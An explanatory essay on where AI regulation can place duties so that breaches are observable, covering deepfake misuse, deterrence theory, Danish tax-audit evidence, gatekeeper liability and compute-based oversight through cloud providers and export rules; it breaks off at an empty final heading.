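# Placing AI regulation where conduct can be observed

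## What does it mean to regulate AI where conduct can be seen?

AI regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place on the people and firms who make, distribute and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Such laws can bind chip makers, developers of large models, employers who use software to screen job applicants, and teenagers who make fake pictures. The actor or step on which lawmakers place a duty is called its control point.

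A duty has little effect if nobody can tell when someone breaks it. The choice of control point therefore depends partly on observability, meaning how reliably and cheaply an enforcer can detect an act and tie it to a responsible person.

### From chips to use

Developing advanced AI starts with chips. A handful of companies, chiefly NVIDIA, AMD and Google, design them, and even fewer manufacture them. Developers buy these chips by the thousand or rent time on them from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. The processing power they use is called compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In training, the developer runs a large body of text or images through the machines while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, and anyone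 who has the file containing them can copy, run and alter it.

The developer then decides how to release the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights in a file that anyone may download. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai store these files, and network operators transmit them to whoever requests them. Deployment means building the model into a product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The last stage is use. Each time a user asks for an answer or a picture, a computer has to run the trained model, a step called inference, and it matters a good deal whose computer that is.

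"Pipeline" is a simplification. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the ties among roughly 9,700 organisations through more than 13,000 public documents and describes a network with loops, where one firm often holds several roles. Google, for example, rents out computers, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells the finished products. For that reason, Curl and Rozenshtein sort actors by what they do in a given case rather than by company. Their seven-stage map includes the suppliers of training data and the "enabling platforms" (marketplaces, gig-work sites, social networks) through which a model's output reaches the world.

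### Four questions about observability

An official can easily check whether a chip shipment crossed a border, or whether a developer submitted a model for review before release. It is much harder to check whether a company's internal safety practice matches its public promises. Curl and Rozenshtein note that enforcement in such cases relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and catch fewer violations. We can divide this difficulty into four questions.

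Deterrence depends heavily on whether anyone can detect an act and whether the enforcer can attribute it to someone, as the next section explains. A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies thousands of chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power, some of them visible on satellite images. A fake video may be easy to see but hard to trace, because its maker used an anonymous account on a foreign server. Marketplaces have a related problem with AI agents, programs that browse and buy on a user's behalf. A marketplace often cannot tell whether a person or an agent placed an order, and a rule requiring agents to identify themselves relies on the honesty of the people with most reason to lie.

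The burden of detection and the privacy at risk depend on where detection takes place. Cloud providers already meter their customers' chip-hours for billing, so a duty to report very large users adds fairly little work. Detection is harder for a platform that screens billions of transactions. An error rate of one in a thousand means a million mistakes for every billion transactions, and each mistake either lets an offence through or turns away an innocent customer. A cloud provider's business customers worry mostly about the privacy of trade secrets, such as training methods that close monitoring could expose, whereas monitoring people at home puts everything on their computers at risk of exposure.

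### One fake picture, step by step

Suppose a student downloads an image model, adapts it at home, makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and posts it. Such cases are not rare. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a finding that 15 percent of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake (a realistic synthetic image of a real person) depicting someone associated with their school.

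Before the student does anything, a chip maker has sold the processors and a developer has trained and published the model. Both acts are easy to see, but neither reveals anything about the classmate. The developer knows in general that some people will misuse an open image model, but cannot fully prevent this because users can retrain such models so effectively.

When the student then downloads the model, the hosting site can record the download, and the student's internet provider can see a connection to the site. But a download request looks the same whether it comes from this student or from an illustrator, and such requests are common. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, together drew 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote.

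The hosting site would know more if the student chose a variant that someone had already adapted to depict a particular person. Uploaders name and tag such files, so Hawkins and colleagues could count them from public metadata without generating any images. They found almost 35,000 deepfake variants, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Among 2,000 that they examined closely, 96 percent targeted identifiable women, and many showed signs of a sexual purpose that the sites' terms forbid. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, though an ordinary classmate is unlikely to be among them.

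So the student makes a new variant. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains only some small matrices added to the model's layers, which saves much memory and time. It takes as few as 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics-card memory and about 15 minutes. The photographs can come from the classmate's social-media page, where saving them looks like ordinary browsing. The rest can be done on the student's own computer, where the developer has no oversight and the hosting site can't see what happens after the model is downloaded.

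The same is true when the student generates the picture. A hosted service would probably filter the output, and it could keep a record of the request and the account. A copy at home runs without the filter, and no outsider holds a log. This is a private act, meaning conduct on a person's own device or premises that leaves no trace others would normally see. It is the least visible step in the sequence on all four questions. To catch it as it happens, an enforcer would need to monitor people's computers with software or search their homes, including those of the many people who use the same models lawfully. Police with a warrant may later find files on the disk, but they need a reason to look, which will usually come from what the student does next.

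Once the picture is posted, it reaches classmates, the people most likely to recognise the victim. The victim can complain, and the platform holds both the file and the account's records. Detection then takes little official effort because the victim and the audience do most of it. Identifying the poster may still take work if the account is anonymous, though at a school there are few suspects. Nearly all US states prohibit this kind of imagery, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove it when notified. A later section considers whether the law should also cover making it privately.

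Regulating visible conduct, however, means acting late. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that users become liable only after the harm. Taking down a picture cannot undo the harm once a whole school has seen it, and if the student never posts the picture, others may never learn of it. Nobody knows how many such pictures exist, because each of those 15 million downloads could produce any number of images, and the count excludes variants that people share in private groups.

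### Models, uses or companies

Public debate about where duties belong has mostly been about what should bring a person or firm under the law, which is a separate question. There are three main answers to it.

One approach is to regulate models and their training. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is the best-known American attempt. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and, after an amendment, at a compute cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group's final report, still favoured compute as a threshold, saying it may be the "most attractive option", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier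 AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Commenting on the group's work, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed for the time being, provided that lawmakers combine compute with other measures. LawAI argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable, which is an argument for regulating what can be observed.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, would start regulation earlier, while models are still in the laboratory. They point to badly designed experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites, all involving models that no outsider could yet use. Duties that begin at public release would have come too late for these. Rules can also miss incidents that are publicly known. The break-in at Hugging Face became public, yet LawAI's *The EU AI Act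 Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the EU's definition of a serious incident appears to cover damage only to physical property. On that reading, the developer would have had nothing to report. The European Commission has recognised this mismatch in its guidelines.

A deeper problem with using training compute as a trigger is that it may track danger poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that OpenAI released its o1 model shortly after the veto. Much of o1's strength came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. It is also unclear what compute to count, so an enforcer who can see the data centre might still not know whether the duty applies.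 For example, a developer may spend compute on generating synthetic training data, or on a run that fails and has to restart, and two states could treat that compute differently.

The second answer is to regulate uses. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in the outcome, takes this view. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out the firm's case by comparing AI to a hammer. The law punishes the person who hurts someone with a hammer and leaves the making of hammers alone. Lawmakers likewise put no burdens on the protocols underneath websites and email. Perault would spend public money on training prosecutors and enforcing existing laws against fraud and discrimination. John deVadoss, in IEEE Spectrum, also argues for regulating use, and names app stores, cloud services and payment systems as points of enforcement.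 These are intermediaries between the wrongdoer and the harm, and they can often see conduct that a prosecutor cannot.

Support for regulating AI where conduct can be seen has grown more varied. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, holds that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of the most advanced models. The computer scientist Ion Stoica, writing in Fortune (2026), argues that no test before deployment can anticipate every task and tool, some of which do not yet exist, and proposes continuous evaluation in real settings instead. This approach may also have a constitutional advantage if published model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unsettled.

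Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects that rules on use require someone to check everyone's use of everything, which naturally ends in "universal surveillance", whereas a laboratory can handle rules on the technology by itself. Dean Ball, who quotes the passage in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, calls it a serious misunderstanding. Each seems right about different uses. Fraud and posted deepfakes have victims who can complain, so nobody has to watch every user to enforce laws against them. Mowshowitz's worry applies fully to uses that no outsider experiences. The hammer comparison is also weakest for those uses, because an assault with a hammer leaves an injured person.

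Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the third answer, is to regulate the large companies at the frontier as entities. Their sample statute covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They expect five to ten American firms to qualify. They base their approach on the regulation of banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than that of medicines, which regulators approve one by one. A covered developer might have to regularly disclose the new capabilities it has found. It could also have duties that no rule about a particular model would cover, such as guarding algorithmic secrets or screening staff for saboteurs. California has since moved partway toward this approach. Its current law requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million,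 to publish a safety framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

Choosing whether to regulate models, uses or entities settles who owes the duty, but not whether anyone would notice a breach. Each category includes some conduct that is easy to observe and some that is not. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is conspicuous, but the student's 15 minutes of adaptation is also training and is harder to notice. A request passes through someone else's servers when the model is hosted, but not when it runs on a home computer. A company's revenue appears in its accounts and its safety framework on its website, though outsiders can hardly tell whether its staff follow the framework day to day.

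The student's case shows how much this matters. An image model like Stable Diffusion falls far below the compute threshold in Senate Bill 1047, and a small developer would fall below a billion-dollar spending threshold. A rule on use applies to the right person, but an enforcer will usually learn of that person only after the picture is out. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the same difficulty on a larger scale, where dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the big firms. Strict rules on the use and even the possession of powerful models might then seem necessary, they write, but such rules would put personal liberty at serious risk, and they doubt the rules would work without intensive cooperation between states.

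## Why does it matter whether a violation can be detected?

A legal penalty deters people from breaking the law only to the extent that they expect to face it. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this idea in 1968. He held that a useful theory can simply extend economists' usual analysis of choice, without a special account of psychological inadequacy or inherited traits. On this view, offenders compare what they would gain from an offence with what they would probably lose.

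### The deterrence condition

In its simplest form the comparison is an inequality. Let *g* be the person's gain from the violation, *p* the probability that the enforcer detects it and punishes the right person, and *F* the penalty in money. Someone who weighs only these things complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. Many people obey the law for other reasons, including a belief that it deserves obedience, which a later section discusses. The condition applies to people for whom those reasons are not enough.

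A made-up example shows how much depends on *p*. Suppose a law forbids something that a million people could do on their home computers, and that doing it is worth $200 to each of them. If the police catch one offender in 10,000, a $5,000 fine amounts to an expected fine of only 50 cents, and the fine would have to exceed $2 million to deter anyone. The police could instead keep the $5,000 fine and raise the chance of detection above 4 percent. But if the act leaves no evidence outside the home, they would have to examine about 40,000 computers at random. The more people obeyed the law, the more of those computers would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

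Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten firms must each test a model before release, and that skipping the test saves a firm $20 million. An inspector asks every firm for its test report and notices a missing or faked one 80% of the time. Any fine above $25 million makes cheating unprofitable on average. The gain from cheating is 100,000 times larger than in the home-computer case, but the necessary fine is only 12.5 times larger. The inspector has only ten reports to read, and firms of this size can probably pay the fine.

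### Why a larger penalty does not fill the gap

Halving the chance of detection and doubling the fine saves money on police and leaves the expected penalty unchanged, so the inequality still holds. By this reasoning, the best policy is the severest possible penalty with the lowest possible chance of detection. Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, found that extreme sanctions are indeed optimal, under a wide range of assumptions, when each kind of enforcement effort can catch only one kind of offence. But an officer on patrol can catch many kinds. Patrols frequent enough to deter robbery already have a fair chance of catching vandals, so vandalism doesn't need an extreme penalty. Ordinary patrols can't detect acts on a private computer, so the theory most strongly favours extreme penalties for these acts, where such penalties are hardest to defend.

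One obstacle is that people cannot pay more than they have. A student with $3,000 can pay only $3,000 of a $2 million fine. Prison allows a harsher penalty, but it uses up public resources in a way that fines do not, so Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, would turn to it only after fines have exhausted a person's wealth.

Another obstacle is what offenders believe. In *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, the last chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham accepted that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain, but called the exercise "guess-work". Some people will not have heard of the law, and people differ in how strongly they are tempted and how much they fear the penalty. A punishment deters others only if they expect to suffer similarly for similar offences,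 and that expectation depends on detection. Someone under strong temptation may treat a small chance of punishment as no chance. Society then bears nearly as many offences as before, as well as the severe suffering of the unlucky few who are punished.

A harsher sentence also makes a wrongful conviction more unjust. Courts sometimes convict the wrong person, which is a real danger when several people share a computer. And if a lesser act already carries the maximum sentence, the law cannot punish a graver one more heavily. If making a fake nude picture in private carried the maximum sentence, the threat of a longer sentence could not deter its maker from posting it.

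### Evidence from Danish tax returns

Tax is an unusually clean test of whether detection matters, because the same taxpayers earn some income that the authorities can see and some that they cannot. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax office, while a self-employed plumber's earnings may appear only on the plumber's own return.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a stratified and representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. In the first year, the tax authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both groups. The researchers could then measure how much people had hidden and whether they changed their behaviour when they thought detection was more likely.

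The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for income that a third party had reported and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. Those figures imply an overall evasion rate of about 2 percent, with nearly nine-tenths of the evasion coming from the 5 percent of income that only the taxpayer had reported.

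The comparison between the two kinds of income was not randomised. Self-employed people may differ from employees in their attitude to risk or to the state. Auditors can also miss cash that left no record, in which case 37 percent is too low. The audits and letters are better evidence of cause. In the 2010 working paper, Kleven and colleagues found that audited people later declared substantially more self-reported income. The letters also had a significant effect, which was larger when they stated a higher probability of audit, as the deterrence condition predicts when *p* rises and *F* stays the same.

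The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* reports the researchers' conclusion that tax evasion is low in rich countries more because of third-party reporting than because taxpayers are morally reluctant to cheat. The employer's role seems the most useful detail for deciding where to place legal duties, because an employer already knows the wage and can report it with little extra effort. The experiment is less encouraging for cases where no such party exists, since audits raised compliance by examining people's affairs closely.

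### Proof inside the home

Close examination can do harm that the inequality leaves out, and Bentham thought this harm decisive for some offences. He argued that no legal punishment, not even torture, could stamp out drunkenness and fornication, and that the attempt would do a thousand times more harm than the offences. The chief difficulty was evidence, which officials could not gather with any prospect of success without "spreading dismay through every family" and setting relatives against one another. He thought the law should go no further than a slight censure, and only in notorious cases, where the conduct was already public.

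This argument is about how the state would prove a violation, and it applies as strongly to the laptop as to the bedroom. The state could get evidence only from monitoring software, searches, or informers within the household.

But Bentham chose offences that he regarded as harming mainly the offender. In the same chapter he says there are few cases, if any, in which the law should not punish someone for injuring a neighbour. A student who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate has arguably wronged the classmate even before anyone else sees it, and if so, the act belongs with injuries to a neighbour. The comparison Bentham insisted on, between the harm a rule prevents and the harm officials do in looking for breaches, still applies to such cases. A rule that applies only once police already have good reason to examine a device leads to far less harm from searches than one that depends on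 routine inspection, but it also deters less.

### Before the act, at the act or after the harm

If an act is hard to see, lawmakers can often choose a different moment to intervene. In his 2003 chapter, Shavell distinguishes three options. The law can prevent an act, as when a fence around a reservoir prevents pollution. It can punish an act whether or not it does harm, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can punish only when harm follows, as in a lawsuit after a car accident.

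The choice between punishing dangerous acts and waiting for harm depends partly on who has the information. If the state can't tell how dangerous an act is, waiting for harm provides evidence. Waiting also keeps enforcement costs down, because most careless acts injure nobody. Shavell guesses that a system punishing every dangerous act would face at least a thousand times as many cases as accident law does now. Victims often know who harmed them and have a reason to come forward, so society gets their information with little effort. The classmate who finds a fake picture online is in this position, at least when the poster can be identified.

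Punishing only after harm occurs works badly when the harm may exceed anything the offender could pay. In an example from Shavell, an act benefits the person who commits it by 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The act is undesirable because its expected harm is 100. If the law punishes only after harm, the threat deters only people with at least 500 to lose, since 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the penalty is for the act itself and is certain, assets of 50 are enough. This is a strong reason to regulate nuclear plants before they leak, and it also applies to AI developers whose models could cause damage far beyond the developers' wealth.

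That example assumes the state is certain to detect the act. Suppose the state noticed it only one time in twenty. The author would then need assets of 1,000 before the penalty deterred, twice what the rule based on harm requires. With Shavell's numbers, and assuming that the victim can always identify the author, punishing the act is better only if the state detects it more than one time in ten. Early intervention therefore has an advantage where the early step is visible. Shavell observes that fire regulators follow this pattern, requiring sprinklers and marked exits, which an inspector can check in a visit, while mostly not regulating how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement.

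*How to Deter Crimes?*, a theoretical paper on how a state should divide its enforcement effort, recommends that when one crime supplies another, the state should focus on the supply, for example by putting drug smuggling ahead of street dealing. It makes exceptions when arresting the later offenders could help to trace and discourage suppliers, and when the supply does negligible harm unless the later crime follows. Much of the AI pipeline fits the second exception, since selling a chip or publishing an image model harms nobody by itself.

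### Rules whose breach is easy to see

Lawmakers can also change what counts as a breach. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer compare a special tax on Sunday liquor sales with a ban on them. The tax is better in principle, because customers who badly want a bottle on Sunday can pay extra for it, but it is harder to enforce. A shop can record a Sunday sale as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through the books to find out. A breach of the ban is visible from the street, to inspectors and to neighbours, who can complain.

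In their model, an enforcer gains *A* from a conviction. Proving any breach in court costs *c*. Finding an unpaid tax costs a further *K*, whereas finding a breach of the ban costs nothing. If *A* exceeds *K* + *c*, the enforcer will pursue tax evaders and the tax is the better policy. If *A* lies between *c* and *K* + *c*, only the ban is enforceable. For example, with invented values of 10 for *A*, 4 for *c* and 8 for *K*, pursuing a tax evader would cost 12 to gain 10, while enforcing the ban would cost 4. If *A* is less than *c*, neither rule is enforceable, and the government can only leave the activity alone.

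Glaeser and Shleifer's model supports crude, visible rules only under their assumption that the activity does more harm than good when unregulated, so that banning it is better than leaving it alone. That may be true of a dangerous pollutant, but it is much less clearly true of open-weight models. A ban on these models would be easier to police than a rule about particular uses, but it would also stop a great deal of useful work.

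### Intermediaries and large firms

A Danish employer who reports wages is helping to enforce a duty that belongs to someone else. The law can go further and penalise a third party for failing to stop a wrong. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when it should do this to people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He had lawyers and accountants chiefly in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the framework to internet companies and sets out Kraakman's four conditions:

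1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private reason to prevent it, or none.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent customers, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more intrusive.

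When wrongdoers are hard to observe, the first condition is easier to satisfy, which is why gatekeepers look attractive in the AI pipeline. The third condition is harder to meet. A cloud provider can refuse to rent chips to a suspicious customer, which matters if the customer needs thousands of them but has little effect on someone whose model runs on a home graphics card.

Gatekeepers may also prefer not to know about violations. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher, and so as more answerable for a defamatory message, largely because Prodigy screened what its users posted. Four years earlier another court had excused a rival, CompuServe, which it considered a passive conduit. Zittrain reports that the Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might now want to become more passive. Congress later overrode the decision, but any rule that raises liability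 with knowledge carries the same risk. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, adds that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongs. He considers such liability hard to justify, because its supporters must show that adding it deters wrongs at lower cost than relying on direct liability for the wrongdoers. He still favours a proposal to have gatekeepers report mere suspicions to a regulator. It is hard to decide how much protection a report should earn, because too little makes reporting just another burden, while too much gives a firm that has reported less reason to keep investigating.

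An organisation's size matters as well as its position. In *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy*, Swire (1998) compares large organisations with major operations in a country to elephants. They are powerful and thick-skinned but can't hide, so once a law passes they will probably have to comply. Mice are small and mobile, like a pirate site that reopens on another server the day after it closes. Swire (2005) adds in *Elephants and mice revisited* that stopping one mouse is hard and there is rarely only one. Basu and Dixit (2017) make a similar argument from economics, that a government can oversee a few firms more easily than many small ones, which may be "too small to regulate".

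Large firms also tend to have more to lose. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*, a law-review article, cites numerous analyses suggesting that large firms' visibility makes their misconduct more likely to be discovered, and that they face heavier damages and more harm to their reputation when it is. Both *p* and *F* in the deterrence condition would then be higher. But a large firm's internal conduct, such as a large AI developer's safety practices, can still be hard to see.

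### When the visible thing is not the harm

All these methods apply the law to a proxy, something easier to observe than the harm itself. Sprinklers are a proxy for fire safety, and the amount of compute in a training run is a proxy for a model's danger. The main objection to placing duties where conduct is visible is that the proxy can stop tracking the harm, and that the rule itself may cause this.

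Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account in 1991. Their model concerns a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer rewards the measurable tasks strongly, the worker shifts effort to them from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and reasoning. The employer can therefore do better by rewarding the measurable tasks weakly or not at all, even though the measurements are accurate.

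In an invented example, an AI developer has 100 hours a week for safety work. An hour spent on documents that a regulator will check adds 1 unit of safety, and an hour spent looking for unknown faults adds 3. The developer spends 40 hours on documents and 60 on faults, which yields 220 units. A new law then penalises poor documents, and the developer shifts to 80 hours on documents and 20 on faults, which yields 140. The regulator sees better documents, but the public is less safe. If the developer instead hires more staff, keeps 60 hours for faults and spends 100 on documents, the total rises to 280. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on whether it produces new safety work or diverts existing work. A careless firm that did no safety work before has none to divert, so even a law that checks a crude proxy for safety will probably improve it. The risk of making things worse is greatest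 with firms that were already conscientious.

People can also shift their activity entirely out of the channel that regulators watch, which is known as displacement. Glaeser and Shleifer mention that when Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks kept borrowing through complex swap contracts with Western firms. *How to Deter Crimes?* warns that where nobody can measure a crime reliably, officials may likewise move resources from hidden offences such as corruption to offences that appear in the statistics, such as burglary.

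A proxy can still be useful, because a rule against the harm itself is seldom perfectly enforced. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 700 of every 1,000 harmful acts pass through a hosting site. A duty on the site blocks all 700, but 300 of the people responsible find another route. The duty still prevents 400 acts, far more than a direct ban would prevent if police caught one offender in 10,000. A lawmaker has to weigh those 400 acts against the lawful uploads the site blocks by mistake, the cost of screening, and the movement of 300 offenders to places that are harder to watch.

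A proxy is worth using when it prevents enough harm to outweigh those losses and does better than the other rules an enforcer could apply in practice. It is most likely to pass when faking compliance takes nearly as many resources as complying, and when other ways around the rule are slow, expensive or visible. A sprinkler system does well on these tests because an inspector can turn it on, while a written safety policy does worse.

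A proxy's value can also fall over time as people learn what the enforcer measures, so somebody has to keep comparing the proxy with the harm. The Danish authorities could do this because they thoroughly audited a random sample of people, including those whose returns gave no cause for suspicion. Reports from employers and banks could not have revealed how much other income people were hiding. Random checks are practical for a tax office, and probably for a regulator with ten large developers to inspect. Random checks on a million home computers would again mean the searches that Bentham warned against.

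## What can be seen in chips and data centres?

Lawmakers who want a proxy for the danger of an AI model have mostly chosen training compute. Much of the case for this choice comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and judged compute the easiest to govern.

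Large data centres are visible largely because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip widely used for AI in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Its owner needs a very large building, permits and a grid connection. Two people can use the same idea at once, but not the same chip's capacity. Whoever holds a chip can also cut a user off, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and very few firms make them. In early 2024, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. NVIDIA designed more than 90 percent of the AI processors going into data centres.

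From outside, though, an official can learn little more than that a building exists. Most large data centres do mainly ordinary computing rather than AI. Some could be underground, although when Sastry and colleagues wrote, nobody had demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer, and hiding one would probably cost a lot more. Even an official who finds the right building can't tell which models are inside or whether anyone is training one. Amazon Web Services, for example, estimated that 90 percent of its AI workload was inference, which means running models that are already trained. To learn more, the official needs records from someone who works with the machines.

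### Counting a training run

Engineers estimate training compute from two numbers: the model's parameters (*N*), which for this purpose are its weights, and the tokens it trains on (*D*), which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* is the number in use.

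Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. With half as much text, the total would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

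An outsider may know neither number, since many developers keep them secret, but the run's total compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the invented run in about 35 days, drawing nearly 13 megawatts throughout. A cloud provider's invoice shows how many chips were used and for how many days. If the developer declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the figure calculated from the invoice is twice that, a regulator can ask why. The explanation may be innocent, because failed runs and experiments also use chip time.

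### What a cloud provider can tell

This is the main attraction of placing duties on the firms that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these firms, and each depends on a different kind of knowledge.

As securers, providers would protect buildings and networks so that thieves cannot take a customer's weights. This requires detecting intruders, which providers can do partly by watching for unusual power and compute use, without knowing what the customer is building. As record-keepers, they would log who used how much compute and when. These records are mainly useful after an incident, when investigators want to link a model to a person.

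Verification is harder. The provider would check that customers are who they claim to be, and that their activity matches what they have told the government. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use data they already hold to work out whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used. Providers cannot currently tell what data a model trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data, which are trade secrets. "Confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps a job secret but can certify facts about it, might eventually let a customer prove that it ran the test without revealing anything else. That still needs research, as does the problem of customers who disguise training as something else.

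As enforcers, providers would refuse or withdraw service, for example from a developer without a required licence. How well they can do this depends on what they know as verifiers. A provider can be much more confident in cutting off a customer who has used too much compute without permission than one who has put it to bad use.

Airlines and banks already check identities and keep records for governments. The comparison with cloud providers is weaker in one respect, because several of the largest AI developers are also cloud providers or have close partnerships with one. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's use of its own chips like a customer's, which closes the legal loophole but does not supply an independent observer. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, the invoice that might have exposed a false declaration is an internal document. Such firms seem to need an outside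 audit, since the cloud provider adds little independent scrutiny.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute

A know-your-customer rule requires a firm to verify a customer's identity before serving them. For cloud computing in the United States, the idea entered policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which called for providers to identify their foreign customers and report foreign training of highly capable models. It also required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

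Export law left a related gap, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over the internet fell outside its export rules. Data centres could therefore let customers use chips remotely from countries where shipping those chips would have needed a licence, according to Wiley's law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

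The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule, narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may change.

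According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the 40 percent rate used above, that many chips would need just over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 line. The limit therefore covers customers much smaller than those who train the largest models.

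The duty applies when a seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A firm that ignores obvious signs can therefore still be liable, which partly addresses the worry that gatekeepers will prefer ignorance. But due diligence produces only a name and a chain of ownership on paper, so a shell company with a well-hidden parent may pass.

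The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers. Whether a customer qualifies depends on what the chips are doing, which is much harder for a data centre to establish than who is paying. A customer could describe its work as recommendation and train a different kind of model. Providers may be able to tell large training runs from inference, but that would not be enough to verify the exemption, because recommender systems also need training.

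None of this amounts to a general know-your-customer law, because an American start-up with American owners can rent chips in Virginia without coming under the new rule. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend identification to domestic customers at the frontier, since dangerous models can also be developed domestically. There would be few customers to check at that scale. Applying the same duty to everyone who rents a single chip would burden many students and small businesses and reveal little.

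### Locating a chip by the delay of a signal

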